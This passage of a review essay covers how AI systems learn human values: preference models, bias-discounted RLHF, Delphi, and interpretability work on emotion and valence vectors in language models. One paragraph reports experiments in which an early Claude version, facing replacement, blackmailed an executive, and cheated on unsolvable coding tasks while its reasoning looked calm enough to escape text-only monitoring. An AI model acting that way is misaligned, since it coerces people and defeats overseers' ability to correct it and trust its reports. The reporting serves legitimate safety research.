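| Decision tree | 83 | 79 | 82 |
| Neural network | 89 | 86 | 87 |

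For real people, the two-step model did no better than logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts. The one-point gap in the second study is much smaller than the differences between participants, so the accuracy figures do not show that people think in two steps.

The model adds a readable description of a person's choices. For one participant, it suggested that having any dependents mattered far more than how many, that past crimes hardly mattered, and that extra years of life counted only when a patient had no dependents. Logistic regression missed the first and third of these patterns. The model predicted this person's choices 78 per cent of the time, against 76 per cent for logistic regression. For the invented judges, Cousins and colleagues knew the true rules, and the model recovered them well. They had no known rules to check the real participant's description against, and that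 person might not recognise it.

The two-step model still gives each patient a total and bases the choice on the difference between the totals, so it cannot represent someone with circular preferences, who prefers patient A to B, B to C, and C to A.

### Discounting biased judgements

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, changed how much a system trusts each comparison. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training with a reward model.) They use a more general version of the formula:

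P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−β(rA − rB))

The number β describes how reliably the judge picks the option with the higher score. At β = 0, the judge is equally likely to pick either option. Developers normally use one value for everybody, but Horter and colleagues used a language model to estimate how likely each choice was to reflect a cognitive bias, and lowered β when bias seemed likely.

With the earlier scores of 2 and 0.5, if Ruth picks the praise and β is 0.98, the error used to correct the scores is about 0.80. If the system detects possible bias and sets β to 0.018, the error is about 0.009, so her choice barely changes the scores.

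Horter and colleagues took most of their data from a collection of about 29,000 test cases covering 29 biases. One famous bias involves Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination. Most people think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The researchers created the preferences themselves, without human raters, and made the biased answer win three times out of four.

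A language model gave the right answer 42.4 per cent of the time without this training, about 1.8 per cent after training with a fixed β, and 67.6 per cent after training with the adjusted β. The drop with a fixed β illustrates a general danger of reward models. If raters prefer the biased answer three times out of four, the reward model scores it only moderately higher, but a system trained to get the highest score will give that answer almost every time. A moral view held by a quarter of raters could almost disappear from the system's answers in the same way.

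The method works only where the language model can recognise the bias. For the 21 biases the model detected best, accuracy was more than 80 percentage points higher than with training that used a fixed β. For the four it detected worst, the gain was at most one point. Horter and colleagues also tuned the method using some cases with known right answers, which aren't available for moral questions.

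They acknowledge that letting a language model overrule what people say they prefer risks paternalism. The Linda problem is an easy case because we can use logic to show which answer is correct. If Ruth prefers to praise the novel, she may be giving too much weight to Daniel's immediate reaction, or she may value kindness more than the designers do. Similarly, someone who refuses to push a man off a footbridge may be making a mistake or acting on different values. We can't find out which by lowering β, because doing so already assumes that the choice was a mistake.

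### Learning how much each value weighs

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues separate what a value means from how much a person cares about it. Their system first learns to score courses of action on each value, using comparisons that include how much better one course is than the other. It then uses inverse reinforcement learning to estimate from a person's behaviour how much weight they give each value.

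They tested the method in two simulated worlds. In the first, firefighters had to balance professionalism, such as waiting for proper equipment, against saving as many people as possible at any risk. The system recovered the weight the firefighters gave each value almost exactly, and predicted which of two actions they would prefer more than 99 per cent of the time.

The second world was a map of part of Shanghai's road network, where drivers chose routes by sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The system learned to choose exactly the same routes as the drivers, but it sometimes got their values wrong. One driver gave sustainability a weight of 0, comfort 0.33 and efficiency 0.67. The system estimated 0.15 for sustainability, 0.41 for comfort and 0.45 for efficiency. Fast roads in this world also tended to save fuel, so both sets of weights led to the same routes.

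Suppose a new road opens that is equally comfortable and saves one unit of time but uses four extra units of fuel. The driver would take it, since 0.67 × 1 is positive and fuel doesn't matter to them. The system imitated the driver perfectly on the old roads, but it would advise against the new one, because it wrongly learned that the driver wants to save fuel (0.45 × 1 − 0.15 × 4 = −0.15).

Real people's values are likely to be harder to learn. The simulated drivers and firefighters added up weighted values, which real people may not do. They also agreed on what each value meant, whereas two people who both value honesty may disagree about whether silence is a lie.

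### Reading the balance between truth and kindness

A model of how people choose their words comes closer to Ruth's situation. In experiments that Erica Yoon and colleagues published in 2020, people imagined being asked about something they thought was poor, such as a cake or a poem. In the model, speakers weigh three things: telling the truth, making the listener feel good, and appearing to balance the two well. The model explains why people who want to be both honest and kind call a terrible cake "not amazing".

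In *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) gave similar situations to language models and estimated the value weights that best explained their answers. Models that reasoned before answering gave more weight to truth than to making the listener feel good. When told to prioritise one or the other, the models shifted further than people did.

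They also followed eight training runs that combined two starting models, two sets of preference data and two training methods. The weights changed most in the first quarter of training, and the choice of starting model seemed to matter more than the preference data or the method. This result is tentative because there were only two of each, but if it holds generally, a system's balance between truth and kindness depends less on the raters than on what the model learned before preference training.

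### Delphi's verdicts

*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) describes Delphi, a system trained on 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations. Delphi takes a short description of a situation and returns a verdict, without using a model of the judge. It called killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child acceptable, and killing a bear to please a child wrong. On situations from the same collection that it had not seen, it gave the correct verdict 92.8 per cent of the time, compared with 60.2 per cent for GPT-3, a 2020 language model without this training. Far more capable models have since replaced GPT-3, so the comparison is weak evidence about today's systems.

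The bear examples are impressive because the verdict depends on the purpose of the act, which a system reacting only to the word "killing" would miss. But the test situations came from the same collection as the training data, so the 92.8 per cent figure measures agreement with similar raters about similar cases. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that Delphi was prone to social biases and inconsistent answers. The public sent it more than four million queries, and at the test's error rate it would have got about 290,000 of them wrong.

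*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a response to Delphi, makes three objections. The first is that the data include judgements that are not about morality. Delphi's answer that throwing a metal ball is dangerous, for example, is a warning rather than a moral verdict. The second is that the system averages people's judgements and so hides their disagreements. The third is that Jiang and colleagues present Delphi as descriptive, meaning it reports what people think, when in effect it tells people what is right.

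Jiang and colleagues defend the approach by citing the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 finding the patterns in many people's considered moral judgements. Rawls later added that principles of justice should sometimes overrule what people believe. Jiang and colleagues regard Delphi as a first step that covers only the judgements. That answers someone who expected a complete moral theory, but not the third objection. Delphi's output was "It's wrong" rather than "Most of our raters would call this wrong", which is a prediction that evidence can confirm, and a user could not tell whether nearly all the raters agreed or barely half.

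### An evaluative mind

Delphi learned verdicts without learning to value anything, whereas Julia Haas, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, thinks that moral AI should start from valuing. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *How the evaluative nature of the mind might help* reports a talk in which Haas argued that people usually divide the mind into reasoning and feeling and overlook a third function, assigning value. Value influences even where people look, and people assign it to abstract things such as justice as well as to food and fire. If this ability supports human morality, reinforcement learning agents already have a basic form of what they need for morality, because they too work with rewards and values.

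Haas's view fits the earlier evidence that "emotion against reason" describes moral choice poorly, but it gives designers only very general guidance. Sotala, Crockett and de Font-Reaulx could all accept that the mind assigns value and still recommend different systems. Someone must also decide what a reinforcement learning agent is rewarded for. If the rewards come from a model built from paired comparisons, all the problems with comparisons apply again.

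### Whether good prediction is enough

A developer might reply that none of these theories is necessary. Delphi predicted moral verdicts without one, and logistic regression predicted the kidney choices as well as a model designed to resemble human thinking. With enough examples, a powerful model may learn whatever structure human values have, and building in the wrong theory could make the model worse. One of the papers that Smart and colleagues reviewed similarly assumes that researchers can align a very capable system well enough to avoid catastrophe without first solving philosophical questions about human values.

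Cousins and colleagues accept that an online recommender may only need to predict what people will choose. They think moral decisions are different, partly because people expect an explanation. A patient who does not get a kidney will want to know why, and it is not much of a reason that people usually choose the other patient. A model that predicts people's judgements well but misdescribes the reasoning behind them would give that patient a false explanation.

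The stronger reply is about unfamiliar cases, which de Font-Reaulx calls the value generalization problem. The new road in Shanghai is one example. The experiment by Fornari and colleagues is another, this time with real people. The researchers could only tell their learning models apart by the choices participants made after the shocks or the money stopped, so more data from before the change would not have helped.

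A system trained on many people's responses to many changes in their circumstances might predict their choices after such changes without any theory of how people store values. The case for a theory is therefore strongest in situations nobody has faced, where such data cannot exist yet. A capable AI system would make these situations more common by inventing things and changing how people live. Developers could test the competing approaches by training each one only on choices people made under familiar conditions, then comparing their predictions for the same people after something important had changed.

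## Valence and value inside language models

A language model trained to predict people's words may come to encode value without anyone designing it to. Researchers can look for this by recording the model's internal activity and changing it while the model runs. Experiments published in 2026 found patterns inside several models that represent good and bad and affect what the models choose, much as feelings do in Sotala's account.

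### Vectors for 171 emotions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer represents every token as a list of thousands of numbers. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) searched these numbers for emotion concepts in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

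The researchers started with 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate". For each word, the model wrote 1,200 short stories about characters who felt that emotion. The researchers then ran the stories back through the model, averaged its activity for each emotion, and subtracted the average for all the emotions. This gave them a vector, or list of numbers, for each emotion. They also removed patterns common in emotionally neutral text.

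Suppose the model used only two numbers for each token. If these numbers average (5, 2) in the happy stories and (3, 2) in all the stories, the "happy" vector is (2, 0). The researchers measure how strongly a new passage activates the vector by checking how far the model's numbers point in that direction. They steer the model by adding a multiple of the vector to its numbers while it processes text.

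Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) tested whether vectors made in this way respond only to emotional words. In the test, a user said they had taken some Tylenol, a painkiller, and asked for advice. As the dose became more dangerous, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active. Only the number in the message changed, so the vectors must have responded to what the dose meant.

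In *Negative Before Positive*, Venkatesh (2026) objects that Sofroniew and colleagues did not test whether their vectors detect topics instead of valence. Venkatesh gave three small models sets of sentences, each set covering one topic. One set, for example, described being accepted by a PhD programme, being rejected by it and getting an email about it. In 69 to 85 per cent of the sets, depending on the model, good news made warm replies more likely than the neutral sentence did and bad news made them less likely, which would not happen if the model responded only to the topic.

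Venkatesh then copied the models' activity from the emotional sentences into the neutral ones, one layer at a time. Bad news had its largest effect 14 to 27 per cent of the way through the layers, and good news 53 to 66 per cent. Venkatesh suggests that bad news has its effect earlier because words like "rejected" are easy to recognise without much context. The result also seems to support Carruthers's later view that positive and negative valence are separate magnitudes, but Venkatesh's explanation is simpler.

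### Preferences between 64 activities

Sofroniew and colleagues next tested whether the vectors had anything to do with what Claude preferred. They listed 64 activities and asked the model to choose between them in every possible pair, in both orders, which made 4,032 questions. From the answers they calculated an Elo score for each activity. Elo scores come from chess, where the difference between two players' scores predicts who will win. On the usual scale,

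P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(A − B)/400))

The scores predict preferences using the same formula as reward models, in different units. Two options with equal scores have an even chance of being preferred, and a lead of 400 points gives odds of ten to one. Being trusted with something important scored 2465, formatting data into tables scored 1374, and helping someone defraud elderly people scored 583.

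The researchers then asked the model how it would feel about each activity and measured the vectors' activation while it processed the activity's description. Activation of the "blissful" vector correlated with the Elo scores at 0.71, and activation of the "hostile" vector at −0.74. Each accounts for about half the variation in the scores. But these correlations could arise even if the vectors had no influence on the scores. For example, developers train Claude to refuse to help with fraud, which could lower fraud's score, and descriptions of fraud probably activate the "hostile" vector regardless of that training.

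The researchers used steering to test whether the vectors influence the model's choices. They added a vector while the model processed half of the activities, left the other half alone, and repeated the choices. "Blissful" raised the scores of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. If two activities had been evenly matched, steering one with "blissful" would make the model choose it about 77 per cent of the time, and steering it with "hostile" would make the model choose it about 15 per cent of the time. The researchers tested 35 vectors this way, and those that had correlated more strongly with preference also changed it more (r = 0.85).

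The scores alone do not show what steering changed. Adding "hostile" to "format data into tables" might make the task less attractive, or it might make the model treat the task as one that involves hostility. The difference would hardly matter to Sotala, who treats a value as a concept with a feeling attached. De Font-Reaulx would say that the second case changes only the model's belief about the task, not its values.

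The model also only answered questions about these activities and never did them. Anthropic describes other experiments that tested its behaviour. In one, an early version of Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that was about to be replaced and had found out about an executive's affair. It used blackmail 22 per cent of the time. Steering with "desperate" raised this rate, and steering with "calm" lowered it. In programming tasks that the model could not solve honestly, steering with "desperate" also made it cheat more. In some cases its written reasoning stayed composed, so a system that monitored only the text would have missed the influence.

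While Claude writes a story, these vectors follow the emotions of the character it is writing about, and afterwards they may return to those of the assistant that Claude plays. They therefore do not seem to represent a lasting mood, like Ruth's guilt about lying to Daniel, which can stay with her while she watches a film about somebody else.

### A preference between meaningless labels

Words such as "defraud" already have many associations. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (Berg and Kaiser, 2026) instead attached valence to meaningless labels, such as "Zone W6" and "Zone H0". The paper derived a vector for valence in general by comparing a model's activity on passages about four pleasant states, such as relief, with its activity on passages about four unpleasant ones, such as dread.

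In the first version of the experiment, the model wrote six short descriptions of each of two zones, and the researchers steered it while it wrote about one of them. They then switched off the steering and asked which zone it would like to continue in. The model favoured the steered zone more when the steering had been more positive. But the steering had also changed the descriptions. One negatively steered zone had flickering lights and a crushing silence, and that description alone might lead any reader to prefer the other zone.

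The second version ruled out this explanation. A model stores some of the numbers it computes for each token in a conversation and reuses them later. Berg and Kaiser had the model write all the descriptions without steering. They then ran the finished transcript through the model again, adding the valence vector only while it processed the passages about one zone. With the steering off, they asked the model to choose, and compared its answer with the one it gave after processing the same transcript without steering. The text was identical in both cases, so only the stored numbers could explain a difference.

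Stronger steering produced a larger difference. In one session with OLMo-2-32B, the odds of choosing Zone W6 were about 6 to 1 without steering and 34 to 1 after positive steering. The model chose W6 both times, so steering strengthened its leaning in that session without changing its decision.

Steering of any kind might disturb a model, so Berg and Kaiser also added random vectors of the same size, which had much smaller effects, centred near zero. Vectors for indoor versus outdoor, large versus small, and fast versus slow also had smaller effects than valence in the five models with a clear result. When the question was which zone to avoid, positive steering made the models less likely to name the steered zone, so they were not just repeating whichever label the steering had made more prominent. The effect appeared even when the conversation contained only the labels, without descriptions.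 Most of the models could still repeat the passages accurately, which suggests that the steering had not changed what they remembered about the zones.

Two of the seven models did not show a robust effect. Qwen3-32B showed it only when asked which zone to avoid. Gemma-3-27B tended to choose against a zone after strong steering of any kind, and its valence effect shrank at the highest strengths. When Berg and Kaiser combined the two questions, valence had a larger effect in all seven models than any of 24 random vectors, so these two may have a weaker effect.

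### What the valence attaches to

Berg and Kaiser tested whether the models did something like remembering how they had felt in each zone, as a person might avoid a café because they remember feeling miserable there. They rewrote the transcripts so that someone called Maya visited the zones instead. Steering during Maya's visits changed the model's own choice about as much as steering during its own visits had. It also changed the model's prediction of what Sam would choose, although Sam knew nothing about either zone.

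The models therefore seem to have treated the valence as a fact about the zone that anyone could act on. In this respect they fit Carruthers's theory, in which valence represents value, better than imperativism, under which we would expect a model to seek the pleasant state itself.

Berg and Kaiser tested that too, by giving OLMo-2-32B tools to apply or remove the steering. The model did not know what the steering did and could learn only from its own replies. It removed strong negative steering on about 35 per cent of turns, compared with 4 to 5 per cent for positive steering and 7 per cent for random vectors. When it could apply positive steering, it did so in 13.5 per cent of conversations, which was not reliably more than the 10 per cent among models that had not been steered. However, this experiment did not hold the text constant, so the model may have been reacting to the gloomy replies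 it had just written.

### How valence comes to affect choice

Developers usually train a language model first to predict text, then to follow instructions from examples, and then on people's or models' preferences between answers. Berg and Kaiser compared versions of OLMo-2-32B from each stage. Hidden valence had little effect on choice in the version trained only to predict text. The effect was still small after training on examples and grew mainly during direct preference optimisation, which makes preferred answers more likely without using a separate reward model.

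The valence vector hardly changed between training stages. The model seems to have learned a representation of good and bad from text, which preference training then connected to choice. Anthropic reports that Claude's emotion vectors also come from its early training on text, and that later training changed when they become active. For example, "gloomy" and "reflective" became more active, and "enthusiastic" became less active.

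This evidence comes from a single family of models, and the experiment does not show which feature of the preference data linked valence to choice. If people tended to prefer answers with a positive tone, the model may have learned to favour whatever it represented as positive. Berg and Kaiser accept this kind of explanation, but argue that it does not make the models different from animals, which also learn to connect valence with choice through reward.

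The result also suggests that preference data may change how a system chooses among options people never compared. Training on a preference for one email over another might strengthen a general connection between valence and choice, which would then affect choices about zones, tasks and other unrelated options.

### Moral goodness and the price of a watch

A model could make mistakes if it used one general signal for good and bad to answer unrelated questions. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, tested whether models distinguish moral goodness from good grammar and high prices. They wrote 17 sentences about acts ranging from donating a kidney to attacking a crowd, and made four versions of each with progressively more grammatical errors. They also made versions that mentioned an object, such as a $25 Casio or a $7,500 Omega on a nurse's wrist.

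People's ratings of grammar had almost no correlation with their ratings of morality (0.05), but the correlation was stronger in many models. On a scale from −10 to 10, Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, rated the grammar of "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult" at −3.77, while people rated it 8.22. The model gave 9.29 to a sentence about spending retirement money on clean water, which contained a mistake and which people rated 4.95.

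The table shows how closely some of the models' ratings followed moral goodness and how closely their price ratings followed real prices. A perfect rater would have values near 0, 0 and 1.

| Model | Grammar ratings and morality | Price ratings and morality | Price ratings and real prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.39 | 0.89 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
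| GPT-5.4 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.95 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.94 |

Morality influenced the models' judgments of grammar and price, with little effect in the other direction. This influence was almost absent in the strongest models tested. Asking the weaker models to reason step by step removed most of the effect on grammar, but morality still affected some of these models' judgments of price. Learning from human text therefore does not inevitably produce this entanglement.

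Cho and colleagues also intervened in the smaller models. Reversing the direction that represented morality in Qwen 2.5 7B raised the correlation between its price ratings and real prices from 0.20 to 0.55 at the layer where this worked best, and it also improved the model's grammar ratings. This suggests that moral information had been interfering with the other ratings. It is odd that this worked, because we might expect a reversal to make objects in immoral sentences seem expensive. Cho and colleagues do not know why reversing the direction was more effective than removing it.

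### Whether valence explains the leak

Good acts are usually pleasant to think about and bad ones unpleasant, so the leak might come from valence rather than from morality itself. Cho and colleagues therefore wrote new sentences that were pleasant or unpleasant but morally neutral. One describes someone stepping outside on the first warm day after a long winter, and another describes someone finding a dead rat behind a cupboard.

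Grammar ratings followed the pleasantness of these sentences much less than they had followed morality. Across the 11 models that had shown the leak, the average correlation was 0.18 for pleasantness and 0.37 for morality, and pleasantness had a statistically reliable effect in only one model. The results for price were mixed. Pleasantness had a reliable effect in 8 of 19 models. Price ratings correlated more strongly with pleasantness (0.85) than with morality (0.73) in Qwen 2.5 7B, but much less strongly in OLMo 3.1 32B (0.06 for pleasantness and 0.89 for morality).

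In another test, the researchers paired good acts with unpleasant events and bad acts with pleasant ones. In one sentence, a market trader has a terrible morning but runs after an old man who has overpaid. Qwen 2.5 7B's ratings of grammar and price still followed the morality of the acts after the researchers controlled for valence. Good acts still tended to have higher valence in these sentences, though less than before, according to another language model's ratings.

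Cho and colleagues conclude that the leak reflects moral value specifically. This is convincing for OLMo's prices but less so for grammar in general, because the correlations with pleasantness, though small, were positive in all 11 models. The neutral sentences were also milder (a dead rat is less terrible than an attack on a crowd), so their effect should be weaker. Even so, a model that judged everything with one valence signal should not produce results as different as OLMo's. At least some models appear to represent moral goodness separately from pleasantness, which is evidence against the view that a language model's moral values consist only of valence.

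### Adding emotions to a moral question

Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, changed only the text a model reads, whereas the steering experiments changed its internal activity. They took thousands of everyday situations, such as buying a puppy from a breeder instead of adopting one from a shelter, and added a few words about the narrator's emotion. In one version the narrator buys the puppy "feeling joy", and in another "feeling remorse". Seven models rated how acceptable each version was on a scale from 1 to 7.

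In most of the models, positive emotions made the act more acceptable. Negative emotions usually made it less acceptable, though in two models they made it slightly more acceptable on average. The largest average changes were in Qwen-3-8B, at +1.21 points for positive emotions and −1.15 for negative ones. In GPT-5.1, the corresponding changes were only +0.12 and −0.24.

Saim and Jiang also used groups of four similar claims, two reasonable and two unreasonable. For example, it is reasonable to expect your boyfriend to take you to dinner because it's your anniversary, but not because you cheated on him. All four claims in a group received the same emotion, so the emotion should not have affected which were more reasonable. But with negative emotions, Llama-3.1-8B rated the unreasonable claims higher than the reasonable ones in 20 per cent of the groups, which is the source of the finding that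 emotions can reverse up to a fifth of moral verdicts. For GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Flash, the figure was 3 or 4 per cent.

In the experiments where people smelled something disgusting before making a moral judgement, the person judging felt the emotion. In this experiment the emotion was the narrator's, so the model could use it as evidence about the narrator. Remorse raised acceptability although it is unpleasant, and relief tended to lower it although it is pleasant, which is the opposite of what valence alone would have produced. Saim and Jiang suggest that the models treated remorse as a sign that the narrator recognised a wrong, and relief as a sign that the narrator had expected trouble.

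Four people rated 100 of the situations for comparison. Their average rating was 3.82 for the original versions, 4.02 with a positive emotion and 4.07 with a negative one. Only one of the four showed the pattern typical of the models. Saim and Jiang call the difference between people and models an alignment gap, but four people are too few to establish how people in general respond. Their average ratings also changed about as little as GPT-5.1's, so any gap may exist mainly in the weaker models.

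### How far the comparison with people goes

The vectors in Claude follow the same pattern as the affect heuristic in people, but the evidence of causation is better in the models. The surveys of people's feelings found only correlations, whereas Sofroniew and colleagues changed the vectors and found that the preferences changed too. Their result supports one part of Sotala's theory, that valence attached to a concept *can* guide choices between very different things.

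These findings do not show that people choose in this way, because the models learned from people's descriptions of themselves. When a novelist writes that Ruth dreaded dinner with Daniel, she often makes an excuse on the next page. A model has to learn the connection between dread and avoidance to predict that page. It would learn the same connection if dread in real people were only a by-product of decisions made in some other way. Finding the connection in a model is therefore not independent evidence that it exists in the brain.

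The models also lack much of what gives feelings their role in the human theories. Damasio's markers depend on the body, as do many of Sotala's rewards and the salt-deprived rats' sudden craving for salt. Sofroniew and colleagues expect that a language model has a concept of hunger, as it does of fear, but a model never needs to eat and can't be deprived of salt to test whether its values change. It was trained to predict the next word in a text and to give answers that receive higher ratings, while an animal's rewards depend largely on what happens to the animal.

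The experiments also do not show that models feel anything. A novelist can represent a character's terror while feeling calm, and Claude's vectors respond to the emotions of characters as well as those of the assistant it plays. Sofroniew and colleagues say that their results do not imply any subjective experience. Berg and Kaiser leave the question open and think that no behavioural experiment could settle it. A model's descriptions of itself do not settle it either. In one conversation, OLMo-2-32B removed the negative steering and wrote in the same reply that it had no personal experiences, but training could have produced that statement whether or not it was true.

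The vectors could still help a system learn what a particular person values. Sotala's proposed system needs a map of a person's feelings, and a language model could supply a first guess based on how people in general write about flattery, honesty or being found out. The system could then correct that guess with evidence about Ruth. The guess would be biased, because people tend to write about the values they are pleased to have. The language model would also need to have little entanglement. Otherwise, the system might infer that Ruth cares less about her watch because she was wearing it when she lied to Daniel.
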